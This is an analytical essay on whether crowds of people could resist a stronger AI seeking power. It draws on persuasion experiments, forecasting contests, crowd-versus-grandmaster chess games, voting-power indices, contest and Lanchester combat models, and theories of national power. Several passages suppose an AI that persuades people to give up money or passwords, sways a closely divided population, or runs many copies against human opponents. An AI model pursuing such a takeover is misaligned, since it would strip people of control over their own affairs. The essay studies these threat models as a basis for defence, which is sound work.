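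Later experiments have compared chatbots with human persuaders, which the research above did not do. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots arguing in favour of immigration or a minimum wage moved opinion by 0.203 scale points, compared with 0.135 for human advocates. But the advocates appeared only in a 30- to 60-second video, while the chatbots could answer each participant and typically wrote about 600 words. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) made a fairer comparison, since the humans also held written conversations. It covered 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people, and the AI systems changed political attitudes more than the expert humans, who included professional political canvassers.

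Changing someone's survey answers is easier than changing their behaviour, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, or to give money to the organisations behind them. Conversations with AI had sizable effects on this behaviour too.

Outside an experiment, an AI would first have to get people to listen. Hackenburg and colleagues, who paid their participants, doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political discussions with a chatbot. People would also have to trust the AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that when ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics, it was less persuasive to people who thought it was politically biased. An AI's opponents can use chatbots too. *Persuading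 voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots could win support for either side's candidate in American, Canadian and Polish elections, with stronger effects on people who had opposed the candidate.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. AI's victory over professional canvassers makes this prediction less likely to hold, but does not test it directly, because people lose nothing by agreeing with a statement about immigration and may be glad to have signed a petition. An AI trying to take power from people would have to talk them into giving up money, passwords or legal rights that they had good reason to keep, while other people, and perhaps other AIs, were telling them not to.

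## Whether a crowd decides better than one strong player

People trying to keep an AI from taking power would have to decide together whom to believe and what to do. A group can decide better than any of its members would alone, but it can also adopt a mistake that many of them share. Its size matters less than how often its members are right and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### When a majority beats an expert

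The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the basic result in 1785. Suppose that a group has to choose between two options, one of which is correct, and that each member votes independently and is right with probability p. If p is more than one half, a majority vote is more likely to be right than any one member, and it becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. For an odd number of voters n, the majority is right with probability

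P = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k)

where Σ adds up the terms for every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. With three voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65 percent of the time.

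The table gives the same calculation for larger groups, along with two cases in which voting works less well.

| Number of voters | Each right 60% of the time | The same, but all copy one source 30% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% | 25% |
| 41 | 90% | 81% | 10% |
| 101 | 98% | 87% | 2% |
| No limit | 100% | 88% | 0% |

An expert who is right 90 percent of the time does better than a majority vote of 39 independent voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, but slightly worse than a majority vote of 41. None of the 41 needs to know more than the others, because their mistakes mostly cancel out while their knowledge favors the same answer.

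Mistakes stop cancelling out when people get their opinions from the same place. In the third column, all the voters copy one newspaper 30 percent of the time, and the newspaper is right 60 percent of the time. When they copy it, a million voters are no more accurate than one. Even if the majority were always right the rest of the time, its overall accuracy would be 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 1, or 88 percent, so this crowd could never match the 90 percent expert.

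Whether copying helps or hurts a crowd depends on how good the shared source is. If the newspaper were right 95 percent of the time, the limit would be 98.5 percent, and a group of 11 would be right 81 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if its members never copied.

When the evidence misleads most people, as in the last column, adding voters makes the result worse. A majority of 101 voters who are each right 40 percent of the time is almost always wrong. In a large crowd, a small drop in individual accuracy can make a usually correct majority usually wrong. The majority of 1,001 independent voters is right about 90 percent of the time if each voter is right 52 percent of the time, but only about 10 percent of the time if each is right 48 percent of the time. An AI that wanted a population to choose badly could therefore succeed without fooling everyone, if opinion was fairly evenly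 divided and nobody else was countering its influence.

A group can also do better by giving its more accurate members more weight. If the votes are independent, the best weight for each voter is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's chance of being right. An expert who is right 90 percent of the time then gets about 5.4 times the weight of a voter who is right 60 percent of the time. Together, the expert and 41 such voters would be right about 95 percent of the time, more often than either would be alone. But they would have to know who the expert was, and real groups often disagree about that.

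### Knowledge and methods that a group can combine

Condorcet's voters all answer the same question, but the economist Friedrich Hayek described an advantage of numbers that appears when people answer different ones. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued against central planning on the grounds that much of the knowledge an economy depends on exists only in pieces, scattered among people who know "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper who knows which vessel is about to sail half empty. A planner could reason perfectly and still fail, because nobody could gather all these facts before they went out of date.

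Hayek thought prices solved this problem. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it. Hardly any of them need to know about the mine. They don't vote on how much tin to save, and none of them could have worked it out alone.

An AI that tried to run an economy alone would face the planner's problem, however intelligent it was. The problem might be milder for an AI, since companies already keep digital records of much that only a foreman or shipper used to know, and copies of the AI could work in every warehouse. People would still know things that nobody had written down, and could refuse to share them. But an AI that only wanted to profit from the economy could use the crowd's knowledge through prices, such as the price of tin, which are available to the crowd's opponents too.

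People also differ in how they approach problems. *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004), proves a theorem about such differences that writers often summarise as "diversity trumps ability". In their model, each problem solver starts from a solution and improves it until stuck. A group works in relay, so when one member gets stuck, another tries to improve the result.

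Suppose a problem has four possible solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Ana can get to the best solution from the first or second, but can't improve on the third. Ben can get there only from the third. If each starts from a solution picked at random, Ana averages 3.75 points and Ben 2.75. Ten people who think exactly like Ana would still get stuck if they started from the third solution, while Ana and Ben together always reach the best one.

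Hong and Page assume that no single person can always find the best solution, that someone can improve on any solution that is not the best, and that one type of problem solver is the best individually. They then recruit from a very large pool that contains many people of each type. The ten best individuals are therefore all of the same type. A large enough random group does better because it also includes other types, who can improve on the solutions where the best type gets stuck.

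In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that this result is trivial. The "high-ability" group consists of copies of one person, and the assumptions guarantee that a group containing every type will solve the problem. She also found an error in the theorem as Hong and Page stated it, although an extra assumption repairs it. Their paper included a computer simulation in which random groups beat groups of the best performers by about two points out of 100. Thompson argued that this showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about, rather than the benefits of diversity among people.

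The simulation also used problems in which the values of neighbouring solutions were unrelated, which left little room for expertise. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation with less random problems and found that groups of the best performers could then do better.

Thompson's criticism does not undermine the more modest point that a second Ana adds nothing to a group that already has one. An AI that runs ten thousand copies of itself has much the same limitation. The copies could do far more work than one, but they might all miss the same flaw in a plan. Its developers, or the AI itself, could reduce this problem by combining different models. A human crowd has more variety to begin with, but much of it is useless unless people can recognise a good idea when one of them has it.

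### Chess games against thousands of people

Several of the world's best chess players have played a game against a crowd that voted on each move. Anatoly Karpov easily beat a crowd of internet voters in 1996. Microsoft arranged for Garry Kasparov to play one in 1999. Worried that the voters would blunder early, it recruited four players aged 14 to 19 to recommend moves, asked a grandmaster to comment on the game, and set up a bulletin board for discussion. The crowd, called the World Team, played whichever move received the most votes, even without a majority.

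More than 50,000 people took part in the game against Kasparov. He won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had spent more time analysing it than any other game.

The crowd's strength came largely from a few of its members. Irina Krush, who was 15 and already the US women's champion, found a new tenth move that made the game much more complicated. She then recorded every line of play suggested on the bulletin board, with the replies that refuted it, so the others did not have to repeat the work. Stronger players, including a group of Russian grandmasters, began sending her their ideas. Voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, sometimes against the advice of the other three young analysts. On move 26, her choice won by 42.61 percent to 42.14.

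Voters who followed Krush were not voting independently. For forty moves this helped them, because she was right much more often than they would have been, but it also meant they shared her mistakes. Later computer analysis suggests that the losing mistake came on move 54, when voters followed her and passed over a move suggested by another analyst, Étienne Bacrot, that would have held the draw. *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (The Week in Chess, 2025) instead blames Kasparov's win on voters who ignored the key players' best advice at an important moment. Voters did reject Krush's advice on move 51, but the game was still a theoretical draw after that.

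Discussing the game in public also had a drawback. Kasparov revealed afterwards that he had been reading the bulletin board. By move 59, when the position was lost, some voters backed a deliberate blunder. It won the vote, but Microsoft threw out the result because of ballot stuffing.

In 2024, Viswanathan Anand beat a crowd of about 70,000 people in a 29-day chess game on Chess.com. In 2025, Magnus Carlsen, then the world's top-ranked player, drew with more than 143,000 people after 32 moves, as TarjeiJS reported in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. The crowd cast 508,000 votes, or about 16,000 a move, so most of those who signed up did not vote on most moves.

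The crowd in the Carlsen game had 24 hours to vote on each move, according to Popular Science's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. The game was Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, so neither side could rely on memorised openings. Five coaches, including a grandmaster, gave the crowd analysis and guidance.

The crowd nearly lost the game on its fifth move. About 35 percent voted for a natural-looking bishop move that would have lost a piece, and a safe move won by only 700 votes. This was close to the case in the last column of the table, where most people make the same mistake and adding more people does not help.

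One of the coaches, Dane Mattson, told TarjeiJS that the crowd later became more organised. People began by looking for moves that might "sink the team" and warned one another about them. They agreed in advance on how to answer Carlsen's likely moves, and they exchanged pieces to simplify the position. Carlsen thought he had been slightly better early on, but said the crowd never gave him a chance after that.

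It is hard to tell how much of this was due to computers. In 1999 both sides could use them. Voters ran chess programs at home, and one group linked many machines together, although the programs of the time gave worthless advice in the final stage of the game. Kasparov consulted two other players, and announced his win after a program found a forced checkmate in 28 moves. By the 2025 game, a free program on a phone could beat Carlsen. Chess.com's general rules ban such programs, but it could hardly have checked what 143,000 people were doing at home. A few cheats who argued well in the forum could have made the whole crowd stronger.

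The crowd's improvement from Karpov's game to Carlsen's is weak evidence that larger crowds play better, because the later crowd also had coaches and better discussion. Results also haven't always improved with crowd size. Carlsen drew with the readers of a Norwegian news site in 2002, when he was 11, and beat a crowd of Norwegians in 2014.

Chess also gives a crowd better conditions than a struggle for power would. The two sides start with equal forces and take turns, so Carlsen could not make ten moves while his opponents were still voting. He could not bribe the coaches, shut down the forum or offer half the voters a better deal if they changed sides. The crowd could also count a draw as a success. People resisting an AI might need to hold it off indefinitely, although a lasting stalemate would suit them well if it left them in charge of their own affairs.

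In other ways the game made numbers less useful than they usually are. Thousands of extra voters gave the crowd more ideas but no extra pieces, whereas in a war extra people would add to its fighting strength. The voters could also work on only one problem at a time, while a country's population can grow food, guard power stations and write software at once, without voting on every step.

The gap in ability was also fairly small. Carlsen is a better player than any of the five coaches, but they could understand his plans and explain them to the others. If no human could understand an AI's plans, the crowd would have no one like Krush to follow, unless another AI took that role.

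### Forecasts by AI and by people

Forecasting tournaments test a skill that matters more in politics, and they don't require the two sides to take turns. Entrants give probabilities for events such as elections, price changes and disease outbreaks, and organisers score the forecasts once the results are known. An entrant can be a person, an AI system or the combined forecast of a crowd.

AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks the models are close, partly because they have begun solving important open problems in mathematics. He has been working with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts.

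On September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cup is a seasonal contest on the forecasting website Metaculus, with hundreds of entrants. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on his system, which beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million in total. But the people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and winning means outscoring each of them individually, not outscoring a forecast that combines their views.

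Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which ten of its best human forecasters, called Pros, answer the same questions as AI bots. It combines the Pros' forecasts into one and the ten best bots' forecasts into another. In the table, a score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

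| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Clear lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one in summer 2026 about 94 percent of the time. This does not prove that they are equal. Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95 percent confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the gap in the spring season, so either team might have been a little better. But a gap like the one in early 2025 is very unlikely.

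Individually, the best people still did better than the best bots. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

Wilson also combined the forecasts of all 274 bots, and this much larger team scored −12.08, far worse than the team of the top ten. Condorcet's theorem would favor the larger team only if the extra bots were about as good as the top ten and made different mistakes. Many of them probably met neither condition, since bots often run on the same few models.

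A single developer of forecasting bots can, for a few dollars, get the advantage that a human crowd has when its members' errors cancel out. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, reports that 86 percent of the winners in an autumn 2025 tournament combined several forecasts for each question. Some add a model from a different company because its errors are less like those of the others.

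Other researchers compare AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench test, announced in July 2026 that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median, and one, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above it on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The human forecasts dated from 2024 and covered different questions from the AI forecasts, so the Institute had to adjust for the difference.

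Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that those people had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. In its experience, superforecasters do better when they discuss questions in teams, as the chess players did. The company has an interest in the result, but it is right that the median of people working alone is a weaker opponent than a team. More recently, the Metaculus Pros were also about level with the best bots.

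The price on a prediction market, where people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, is harder to beat. If a contract that pays $1 costs 36 cents, the price implies that the event has about a 36 percent chance of happening. As Hayek described, the price combines what many traders know. ForecastBench includes it in the questions, so Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked which entrants had improved on it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than they would have done by copying the price. None did clearly better, once Dominus allowed for the few that would look good by luck.

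Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to passing as better than the price, and both would have passed if Dominus had tested only those two. Without the price, ordinary AI models scored 51.5 on an index, barely above the 50 given for always answering "50 percent". With the price they scored 68.1, which is still below the 70.93 for simply repeating it. However, these models were at a disadvantage because, unlike traders and specialised bots, they had no access to the news.

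The best AI forecasters in mid-2026 were therefore about as good as a small group of skilled people, and perhaps slightly better than a market. Some have since made money betting against markets. The Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Someone who took large risks could do this partly by luck, though, and many others who tried will have lost their money. As more AI systems trade, market prices will increasingly reflect their forecasts rather than the views of a human crowd.

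People can use these systems too. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company, FutureSearch, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an experiment with 991 people in which help from an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, made human forecasts 24 to 28 percent more accurate. Forecasting would give an AI a large advantage over its opponents if its forecasts were better than any they could buy, or if they could not agree to act on theirs, but little advantage if they could all buy forecasts as good as its own.

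Predicting events is also different from knowing how to change them. An AI planning to take power, or a government trying to prevent it, would need to know what each of its options would lead to. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from Astral Codex Ten, reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely something is if something else happens first. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten they thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions. They are now testing it on a strategy game, where they can return to a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

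Human and AI forecasters have also been poor at predicting AI progress. In summer 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the usual method of starting from past rates and adjusting them slightly may work badly in a field that changes this fast. People who relied on such forecasts to decide when to organise against a dangerous AI could easily start too late.

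## Mathematical models of one strong party against many weaker ones

Condorcet's theorem explains how a crowd can reach the right decision, but the crowd must then act on it against an opponent who may be far stronger than any of its members. Researchers have built simple models of this kind of struggle in voting, contests and battles. In all three, the same crowd can win easily or lose badly depending on whether its members act together.

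### One large shareholder and many small ones

Suppose one shareholder owns 40 percent of a company, thousands of people own tiny parts of the other 60 percent, and a majority of votes decides every question. In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure each voter's power. Imagine that the voters join a coalition one at a time, in random order. The voter who completes the majority is pivotal, and a voter's power is the fraction of all possible orders in which he is pivotal.

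The large shareholder is pivotal if the small ones who join before him own between 10 and 50 percent of the shares. If they own less, his votes do not complete a majority, and if they own more, the coalition already has one. They could own anything from 0 to 60 percent, with every amount equally likely, and 40 of those 60 points make him pivotal. His power is therefore 40/60, or 67 percent. In general, a holder with a share w below one half has power

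w/(1 − w)

If the small shareholders voted as a bloc, they would have 60 percent of the votes and could pass anything without him. His power would be zero, although he would own as many shares as before. The same method gives the results when only some of them unite:

| Share of all votes in the bloc | Large holder's power | Bloc's power | Power of small holders outside the bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
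| None | 67% | – | 33% |
| 30% | 44% | 11% | 44% |
| 40% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 60% | 0% | 100% | – |

When half of the small shareholders unite, the large holder loses a third of his power, but the bloc's members also lose power, with their combined share of it falling from about 17 percent to 11 percent. The shareholders who stayed out gain power because both sides need their votes. Shapley and Shubik noticed that when two big interests are equal in size, small holders have more power per share than either of them, and they suspected that such a situation would be highly unstable.

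These figures depend on how the unorganised voters behave. John Milnor and Shapley, in *Values of Large Games II*, called them an "ocean" to suggest a "total lack of order or cohesion". But Philip Straffin showed that the Shapley–Shubik index is equivalent to assuming that voters tend to vote alike, so that the proportion of small holders voting yes is equally likely to be anything from none to all. A rival measure, the Banzhaf index, is based on each voter choosing independently, as if by tossing a coin. About half the small holders then vote yes and half no, so their votes nearly cancel out and the large holder decides almost every vote. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, gives the example of a voter with 20 percent of the votes when 300 equal small voters share the rest. This voter's power is 25 percent on the Shapley–Shubik index and 99.9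 percent on the Banzhaf index.

In *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, Leech (2002) tested the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices on 444 large British companies. He compared the results with the belief among financiers and earlier researchers that 20 or 30 percent of the shares is usually enough for control if nobody else owns much. At one company, Ropner, the largest shareholder had 41 percent and no other had more than 6 percent. The Shapley–Shubik index gave the largest shareholder 68 percent of the power, while the Banzhaf index gave that shareholder practically all of it. Leech found the Banzhaf result more realistic.

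A second large shareholder greatly reduced the largest one's voting power. The largest shareholders of Securicor and Bulgin each held about 31 percent of the shares. At Securicor, where the next largest held 7 percent, the top shareholder's Banzhaf index was at least 93 percent. At Bulgin, where the next largest held 22 percent, it was between 37 and 55 percent, depending on how dispersed the remaining shares were.

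Both indices assume that everyone votes. If half of the small shareholders in the first example did not vote, the large one would have 40 of the 70 votes cast and would win every time. The formula also applies only to majority rule. The International Monetary Fund's Board of Governors needs 85 percent of the votes for some important decisions, so members who together hold just over 15 percent can block one. A group may therefore need much less unity to block a decision than to pass one.

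### Contests of strength

The larger side always wins a vote, but the stronger side can lose a lawsuit, an election campaign or a war. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a formula for such contests, which Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applies to conflicts of many kinds. If one side has strength x and the other has strength y, the first wins with probability

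P = x^m/(x^m + y^m)

The exponent m describes how decisive a difference in strength is. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, explain that as m approaches zero the contest becomes a lottery in which strength hardly matters, and as m grows without limit the stronger side becomes certain to win. When m is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with a higher m "rich-rewarding" and those with a lower m "poor-rewarding".

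Suppose a party with strength 10 faces 100 people with strength 0.2 each. If all of them mobilise, their combined strength is 20. With m = 3, the strong party wins with probability 1,000/(1,000 + 8,000), or 11 percent. If only ten mobilise, their combined strength is 2 and the strong party wins with probability 1,000/(1,000 + 8), or 99 percent. The table gives its chance of winning for other values.

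| People who mobilise | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 83% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 25 | 59% | 67% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 41% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% |

A high m favours whichever side is stronger, so it helps a united crowd and badly hurts a divided one. When m is low, mobilising makes much less difference, and even ten people have a fair chance.

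Tullock's formula has an odd consequence, which is that a side that commits nothing loses everything to any opponent that commits anything at all. If neither side had committed anything, each could make sure of winning by committing the smallest possible force, so peace could never last. Nor could one side give up while the other kept fighting, because the other side would immediately do better by cutting its own effort. Hirshleifer thought this unrealistic where the losers can hide, information is poor or the winner gets tired, and he proposed that success should depend on the difference in strength:

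P = 1/(1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here k has the same role as m. He interpreted P as either a chance of winning or a share of the prize. In one of his examples, with k at 0.04, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it more commits about 66, and the other does best to commit nothing, because it will keep about 7 percent of the prize anyway. By this reasoning, a crowd might give in to a strong opponent without fighting if its members had less at stake and expected to keep something.

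### Why people may leave the effort to others

Tullock's formula doesn't explain how many people will mobilise. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to act even when all their members want the same thing. Each member benefits from success whether or not she helped, so she has a reason to let the others do the work.

Suppose, with invented figures, that defeat would cost each of the 100 people $10,000 and that joining the effort costs $500. If m is 3 and 50 people have already joined, one more person raises the chance of victory by about 1.5 percentage points. That increase is worth about $15,000 to the whole group but only about $150 to her, so she does better not to join. The same is true however many others join, because she can never raise the chance by more than about 1.7 points. If everyone reasons this way, nobody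 joins and the group is certain to lose $1 million. If all 100 joined, they would spend $50,000 in total and have an 89 percent chance of avoiding that loss.

A larger group makes each person's contribution less noticeable. If 10,000 people shared the same total strength, one person's effort would be worth at most about $1.70 to her but still about $17,000 to the group.

Olson thought that large groups overcome this problem mainly through selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person takes part. A union can pay its striking members, and a state can conscript soldiers and punish those who refuse. Small groups need these incentives less, because each member gets a larger share of the benefit. Sometimes one member has so much at stake that it will bear the whole burden, as a large country might if it expected to lose the most to a common enemy.

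*Entry and disclosure in group contests* (2025) notes that the problem also depends on how individual efforts combine. If only the best effort counts, as when a group needs someone to find a flaw in an opponent's software, one person can succeed on everyone's behalf. If the weakest effort decides the outcome, as it might when several laboratories each have to keep a dangerous AI contained, one careless member can undo everyone else's work. Hausken, in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, finds the problem more severe when people fight over a fixed prize than when each new member of a group also produces something.

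A strong party that is a single agent does not have this problem. Copies of an AI would not have it either if they all wanted the same outcome and none minded doing the risky work. Copies that each cared about their own survival might leave that work to one another, as people do.

Olson's calculation leaves out other motives. People vote in national elections even though one vote almost never decides the result, and some join dangerous protests out of anger or duty. In the example, the 51st person would join if she valued taking part for its own sake at more than $350.

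### Fighting together or in turn

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published his laws of combat during the First World War. In his best-known model, every unit can fire at every enemy unit, and each destroys enemies at a constant rate, which is its quality. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, writes this as two equations:

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

R and G are the numbers of red and green units still fighting, and r and g are their qualities. Each side loses units at a rate that depends on the number and quality of the enemies firing. MacKay shows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle, so the side that starts with the higher value of quality × number² will win. This result is called Lanchester's square law. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also takes longer to destroy.

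Suppose 100 units of quality 25 meet 500 units of quality 1. The first side's strength is 25 × 100², or 250,000, and the second side's is 1 × 500², which is also 250,000, so they destroy each other. If the 500 instead arrive 100 at a time, each group has a strength of only 10,000, and the five groups together have 50,000. The first side finishes with a strength of 200,000, so about 89 of its units survive, and it loses roughly two to each group. To tie while arriving in five equal groups, the second side would need about 1,118 units.

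Lanchester thought that older forms of combat followed a different, linear law. If soldiers fight hand to hand, one against one, extra men have to wait their turn, and strength is quality × number. The same formula applies to artillery firing blindly into an area. Under this law, a crowd gains nothing by concentrating its forces. The 100 strong units would have a strength of 2,500 against 500 and would win with the loss of 20 units, whether their enemies arrived together or in groups.

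MacKay considers a third possibility for battles between a few very effective units and many weak ones. At first, the few can find targets everywhere, while most of the many cannot use their weapons. In the example, the 500 weak units would fall to about 303 by the time the strong side had lost ten. Even if the square law applied from then on, the strong side would be more than twice as strong as the weak side. The weak side would lose a battle it should have tied, even though all its units arrived together.

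### Applying the models to real conflicts

Anyone who uses the square law has to decide what counts as a unit. MacKay describes the common mistake of multiplying the number of tanks by their fighting power and adding the result to the number of soldiers, so that 1,000 soldiers and 20 tanks worth 30 soldiers each make 1,600 units. Squaring that total squares the tanks' quality as well as their number. A planner who made the same mistake with the 100 strong units, counting each as 25 ordinary ones, would compare 2,500² with 500² and expect an overwhelming victory instead of a tie.

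An AI running as 10,000 copies in one data centre is hard to count for a related reason. The copies could do 10,000 jobs at once, but opponents could stop them all by cutting off the electricity. If the copies ran in many countries, opponents would have to find and disable them separately. In the model, these are very different forces, although their intelligence and computing power might be identical.

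It is also hard to know how decisive a difference in strength would be. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, calls this a crucial determinant of the outcome. Yet Jia and Skaperdas found very few attempts to estimate it from real wars, partly because military strength is hard to measure. One of the studies they review, by Ralph Rotte and Christoph Schmidt, used records of battles since 1600. Increasing the ratio of the attacker's force to the defender's by one raised the attacker's chance of success by about 5 percentage points, while better leadership raised it by about 45. Military historians rated the leadership knowing who had won, which may have influenced their ratings, although other researchers found little sign of this.

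Lanchester's hypothesis that stronger forces always win is even more doubtful. Hirshleifer notes that it amounts to an infinite m in Tullock's formula. The American invasion of Iwo Jima in 1945 gives the square law only limited support over its rivals. According to *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025), the square law fits the battle with an R² of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit, but a logarithmic law scores 0.94 and a linear law 0.90. None of the basic laws fits the battle of Kursk, where German and Soviet tanks fought in 1943. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes such failures to the many chance events in combat.

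Lanchester meant his model to describe fighting between aircraft, but Horwood, MacKay and Price found that data from several air campaigns did not follow the square law either. Numbers had different effects for attackers and defenders, whereas the square law treats the two sides alike.

MacKay thinks a poor fit is to be expected. The model assumes constant slaughter, in which hardly anyone could keep accurate records, whereas the battles with good records tend to be series of small engagements. He values the model for making people think about the conditions of a fight, but considers its generalised versions of little use for predicting a particular battle, because the best-fitting exponents vary enormously between battles.

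The square law implies that a crowd should attack together, but a low enough exponent implies that it should split up. MacKay reports that Dean Hartley's analysis of many battles suggests that strength rises with roughly the 0.7th power of numbers, not the square. With an exponent of 0.7, the 100 strong units would lose about 17 of their number to 500 enemies who arrived together, but about 27 to the same enemies in five separate groups.

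## Why the side with more resources sometimes loses

Lanchester's laws and the other formulas for conflict require a figure for each side's strength. Some scholars of international relations measure strength by adding up a state's resources, such as people, soldiers, factories and money. Critics follow Dahl and treat power as a relation between particular parties over a particular issue. In their view, a state may be able to deter one enemy from invading but unable to make another change its government, even though it has the same resources in both cases.

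Comparing total resources sometimes predicts the wrong winner, as it did when the United States fought North Vietnam. Baldwin (1979), in *Power Analysis and World Politics*, called this "the paradox of unrealized power" and compared two explanations. The usual one is that the stronger side lacked the skill or the will to use its resources. Baldwin thought it more likely that analysts had misjudged those resources, which were suited to a different kind of contest, just as a strong bridge hand may not win at poker.

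Nuclear-armed aircraft may deter other states from attacking, but they could not rescue the *Pueblo*, an American ship that North Korea seized in 1968. A resource can even become a liability. Baldwin remarks that a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would be certain to lose. People can exchange money for almost any other economic resource, so the owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory, but a state cannot trade its nuclear deterrent for leadership of the Third World.

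Anyone can say after a defeat that the loser had the wrong resources, so this explanation could become an excuse. To prevent that, Baldwin proposed specifying beforehand who is trying to get whom to do what. Similarly, it helps to know whether an architect is building a birdhouse or a cathedral before judging whether he has enough materials. Baldwin also accepted that some resources are useful in more situations than others, and expected money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises to be among the most widely useful. A fast and knowledgeable AI would start with plenty of information and, in effect, plenty of time, but it might have to acquire the money and the reputation.

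### Subtracting the costs

The political scientist Michael Beckley keeps the idea of measuring resources but thinks most people measure them badly. A large, poor country has a big economy and a big army, but it uses up most of its output in feeding, policing and protecting its own people. *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion of his 2018 book, describes how he subtracts such liabilities from a country's assets to find its net resources. Because full accounts rarely exist for earlier periods, he also uses a simple index:

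GDP × GDP per person

Beckley's index equals population × (GDP per person)². The squared term is closer to a measure of quality, whereas Lanchester's square law squares the number of units. A country with ten times as many people as its rival needs about a third of the rival's income per person to match it on the index.

The index can reverse a ranking based on total output. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that China's economy in 1870 was nearly twice the size of Britain's, but its income per person was about a sixth as high. Britain therefore scores about three times as high on the index, which fits the outcome of the Opium Wars better than total output does. Beckley tested the idea on wars and disputes involving great powers over two centuries, and found that net measures predicted the outcomes more accurately than gross ones. He also substituted his index for the usual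 measures in recently published studies, and it fitted the data better in most of them.

Baldwin's paradox remains even with a better measure of resources. Beckley's index makes the American defeat in Vietnam harder to explain, because Americans were both richer and more numerous than the North Vietnamese. But Beckley's point about upkeep applies to AI. Ten thousand copies of a system need chips, electricity and repairs, and only the resources left after meeting those needs are available for a struggle.

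### Wars between unequal sides

*Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) explains defeats like those in Vietnam and Algeria by the difference in what the two sides had at stake. A big country fighting a small one far away is in no danger of being conquered. The war competes with the big country's other goals for money and attention, and there are limits on how far the country can escalate. The small country may be fighting for its existence. If the big country does not win quickly, its public or rival politicians may force the government to give up.

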